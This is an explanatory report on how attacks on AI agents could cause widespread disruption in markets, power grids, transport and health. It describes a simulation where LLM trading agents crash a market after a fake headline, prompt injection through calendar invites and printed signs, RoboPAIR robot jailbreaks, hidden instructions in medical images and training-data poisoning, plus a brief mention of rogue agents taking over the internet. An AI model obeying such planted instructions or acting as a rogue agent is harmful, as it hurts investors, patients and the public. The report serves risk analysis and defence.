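In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) mixed models from different providers. They first gave recent models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google 300 shares in a company and an unsourced headline about an accounting investigation into it. OpenAI's model sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold in every case. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares. The headline, like forged data, contained no planted instruction for a filter to catch.

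The researchers then simulated a thinly traded stock and up to 800 agents that behaved like these models. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, about as long as a popular open-source trading agent needs. Without agents, the headline lowered the price by 0.1%. It caused a flash crash (a fall of at least 5%) in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300.

A mixture of the three models was no safer: the market crashed in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 400. Mixing helps only if the models react differently to the lie. The researchers also replayed a false report of explosions at the White House, which hackers had posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. OpenAI's model nearly always kept its shares, usually on the grounds that the report needed confirmation, while the other two nearly always sold. But in an even mixture of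 400 agents, those two would still supply about 267 sellers, probably enough for a crash.

Timing mattered more. When each agent had its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 still crashed it in 97%.

After the simulated crashes, the price recovered within minutes. The 400 agents managed $12 million of shares, and the headline cost the agents' owners 5.2% of that, or about $620,000. Crashing a market ten times as deep would take about 3,000 agents. That is about 2% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but they would all have to hold the same stock and react the same way.

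The table shows how well different controls worked with 400 DeepSeek agents. The last column covers a crash that began with a large sale by somebody else.

| Control | Average fall after the fake headline | Average fall in the other crash |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| US exchanges' trading pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Agents need a second news source | 0.1% | 17.3% |
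| Position and loss limits that halt an agent | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze on agents' orders after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause never started after the fake headline because exchanges compare the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and the agents sold gradually enough to pull that average down too. The limits and the freeze worked much better, and a deceived model cannot override them because they run outside it.

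Badly designed limits can make shocks worse. When the researchers had agents sell their shares at a 3% loss instead of halting, 400 of 450 shocks turned into a fall of more than half, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits.

Conventional traders already face similar rules. US brokers must block orders above preset limits, and firms that trade by algorithm in the EU must have a kill switch. None of the 15 academic designs for trading agents that Wang and Saxena reviewed fully describes such controls. But the seven with published code cannot place real orders until somebody connects them to a broker.

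Language models may also make some kinds of panic less likely. In research from the ECB, the euro area's central bank, they were less prone to runs than another kind of algorithm, though their behaviour was varied and unpredictable. This suggests that herding depends on the situation and on what the agents read, so the trading results may not apply to bank deposits or investment funds.

#### A model of agents and financial stability

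Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, take a mathematical approach. Both work for the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity. They adapt a formula that banks use for bad loans:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The expected loss on a loan is the chance of default times the share of the money lost times the amount owed. The expected harm from an agent can be calculated the same way, with the amount owed replaced by the blast radius, which is how much the agent can affect. Suppose an agent controls a $2 million account and has a 1% chance of taking a harmful action that loses 40% of what it can reach. The expected harm is $8,000. If the agent can move only $100,000 without approval, the expected harm falls to $400.

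Nagaraj and Lee then show that when many agents are built on one model, the shared model creates a minimum level of risk that adding more agents cannot reduce. This minimum rises as more agents join if they increase an attacker's possible gain but not the cost of the attack. Each firm also spends too little on prevention because it ignores the benefit to others. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance, since monitoring cannot remove the shared risk.

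Part of this conclusion follows directly from the assumption in Nagaraj and Lee's model that no review can intercept an irreversible action, which leaves prevention as the only defense. In practice, banks and brokers can often stop a payment or trade after an agent has requested it. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, an automatic freeze prevented most of the damage even though it started only after the price began to fall. The numbers in Nagaraj and Lee's model are also illustrative, so they do not estimate the actual risk.

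#### What financial authorities conclude

Financial authorities have become more concerned over the past year, but mostly about what may happen as AI agents gain authority. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee told members of parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, according to the journalist Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In November 2026, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (the ease of buying and selling), according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

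Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat to financial stability, citing recent incidents involving agents and the growing use of shared technologies and providers. But according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited. It wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority. The Bank is also studying simulated markets in which AI agents manage portfolios.

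Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that a person probably can't realistically be involved in every action an AI agent takes, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Banking Exchange reports that she said circuit breakers or kill switches might be needed instead. Wang and Saxena's results support that approach, as long as the switch stops agents from trading without making them sell.

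### Power and industrial control

Utilities and factories mostly use AI to forecast demand, predict equipment failures and advise operators. An attacker who corrupted a forecast could make a grid operator buy too much or too little power, and one who altered a maintenance record could delay a repair. To cause a blackout, the attacker would usually also have to get past equipment that trips automatically when current or voltage leaves a safe range, whatever an AI model recommends.

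In December 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published guidance with Australian and other partners on using AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions, and recommend human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. An operator that follows this advice faces little risk from an attack that fools a single model. However, the guidance is not evidence of how many operators follow it, and a small water company may have less security than a national grid.

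In 2025, Ben Nassi and colleagues showed that an attacker could control household devices through Google's Gemini assistant. They planted instructions in calendar invitations to a user. When the user asked Gemini about the calendar, the instructions could make it switch on a boiler and open window shutters in a real flat. Google strengthened its defences after the researchers reported the problem.

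An attack that switched on many home heaters at once might disrupt a power grid. Turning on 2-kilowatt heaters in 100,000 homes would raise demand by 200 megawatts, which a grid with 1,000 megawatts of fast reserves could absorb. To use up that reserve, the attack would need to turn on heaters in about 500,000 homes within a short time. A blackout by this route is therefore unlikely unless one AI assistant controls heating in a large share of homes.

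Hackers have caused blackouts without AI. In December 2015, attackers took over control systems at Ukrainian power companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. Engineers restored it by operating equipment manually. Manual control is also the best protection against a failed AI system, if the company keeps enough trained staff.

### Transport and robotics

Vehicles and robots are the clearest cases of AI acting without approval, because nobody can approve each turn of a steering wheel. An attacker without access to the software may still be able to change what the cameras record. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and their colleagues steered a small robotic car by placing printed signs in its view, because the car's vision-language model treated the text as commands. Each sign affects only the vehicles that pass it, so the attack's reach is small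 unless many people copy it.

Jailbreaks can also cause physical harm. Wang and Saxena cite RoboPAIR, an automated attack that got several robots controlled by language models to perform harmful actions. One of them was a real ground vehicle that used GPT-4o for planning. The attacker in these tests could already give the robot commands, whereas a stranger would first need to gain access to it. Speed limits and collision sensors that are separate from the language model would still work, but they might not prevent a robot from blocking an exit or filming somebody.

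A whole fleet can fail together because its vehicles run the same software. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo robotaxis stopped in the road. The cars send confirmation requests to remote staff in some unusual situations, and Waymo said a surge of these requests had caused delays. Staff who can handle scattered requests can be overwhelmed when every vehicle needs help at once. This surge was an accident, but an attacker could try to create a similar one.

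To disrupt self-driving vehicles across many cities, an attacker would probably have to corrupt a software update or the communications between a company and its fleet. Both are targets for conventional cyberattacks. The vehicles usually stop when something goes wrong, so such an attack could block roads without causing many crashes.

### Health and public services

Hospitals use AI to draft clinical notes and phone patients. An attacker might alter a scan, a referral letter or the medical literature that a model learns from. Wang and Saxena summarise two experiments. In one, researchers hid instructions in medical images so that people could not see them, and all four models tested were vulnerable. In the other, researchers replaced 0.001% of the training data with medical misinformation. The resulting models made more medical errors than models trained without it, but matched them on standard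 tests.

Prescribing systems can reject dangerous doses, and pharmacists check prescriptions independently. These controls are good at catching impossible values but worse at catching plausible mistakes, such as a missing allergy. People also tend to accept a computer's advice when it is usually right. Suppose an attack puts an error into 50 of the 50,000 notes a hospital group produces each day, and doctors catch 90% of the errors. Five a day would still enter patients' records, where other doctors and AI tools may copy them.

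Courts have a similar weakness because the opposing side supplies many of the documents that a lawyer's AI tool reads. An instruction hidden in one of them could make the tool omit an important passage from its summary. The lawyer who signs a filing remains responsible for it, but that protects the client only if the lawyer has checked the tool's work.

Benefit offices can harm large numbers of people with one faulty rule. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple automation rather than a language model, wrongly claimed debts from more than 400,000 people. It ran for several years, even though people could appeal. An attack that made an AI system reject valid claims could also last a long time, especially if each applicant assumed the problem affected only them.

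### How likely is widespread disruption?

Those who see a high or growing risk point first to the permissions given to AI agents. *The Mills Review*, from the FCA, expects risks to shift from single firms towards the whole system as AI moves from recommending actions to taking them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that agents may always be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which case developers would be giving more permissions to systems they cannot fully secure. Bengio and colleagues, and Nagaraj and Lee, worry about dependence on a few models.

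Others doubt that attackers will turn these weaknesses into a disaster. Trout and colleagues point out that no universal attack has yet caused a major loss and that developers rebuild their models quickly. Smith and Ingram expect that intruders will often prefer ordinary hacking, and Ori Segal's reading of the Binance theft fits that view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, safeguards will have more time to develop.

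Some sources make points on both sides. Trout and colleagues stress both concentration and fast repair, and the Bank of England reports limited use now but warns about the future.

#### Forecasts and insurers' estimates

Few forecasts that give a time frame cover attacks on AI specifically. In the UK survey, 57% of respondents rated the current risk of criminals exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% did so for the next one to three years. Those threats can include hacking with AI as well as attacks on AI.

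In 2024, the research company Gartner predicted that by 2028, a quarter of company security breaches would trace back to the abuse of AI agents. This is close to the risk discussed here, but a count of breaches does not show how many companies one attack would reach or how much it would cost. In February 2026, Gartner predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028, but that would be an accident rather than an attack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that rogue agents could take over the internet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), but that could happen without an outsider attacking the agents.

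Insurers' figures describe how bad an event could be more than how likely it is. The worst case in Trout and colleagues' report involves about $100 billion of direct damage. In 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated that a major cyberattack on a payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, in a scenario that did not depend on AI. The limits of tens of millions of dollars on AI policies may be more informative, because they suggest that insurers take a shared failure seriously, or at least cannot price it.

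The historical record is too short to show how likely widespread disruption is. Agents with access to email and other tools have been widely available for less than four years. No attack has caused widespread disruption in that time, which is compatible with an average rate of anywhere from zero to about 0.8 such attacks a year (the upper 95% confidence limit).

#### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how many agents can take serious actions without any limit outside the model. The UK survey suggests very few in finance, while the Cloud Security Alliance's figure could imply many. Survey questions about particular actions, such as the largest payment an agent can make alone, would be more useful than questions that use the word "autonomy".

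The sides also disagree about whether one attack would work against many products in use. Sceptics expect differences in permissions, instructions and timing to limit how many products an attack affects. Wang and Saxena's results partly support them, because varying the timing made crashes rarer, though mixing models did not. Nobody has run a comparable test on live products.

Attackers' choices are harder to predict. In 2000, a fake press release cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes, so criminals don't need AI agents for this kind of fraud. They may still prefer to target agents if enough investors use them and if the agents react faster than people and check less.

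Fast repair depends on people noticing an attack and being able to stop it. Only about half of the firms in the UK survey reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about AI from outside providers. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.
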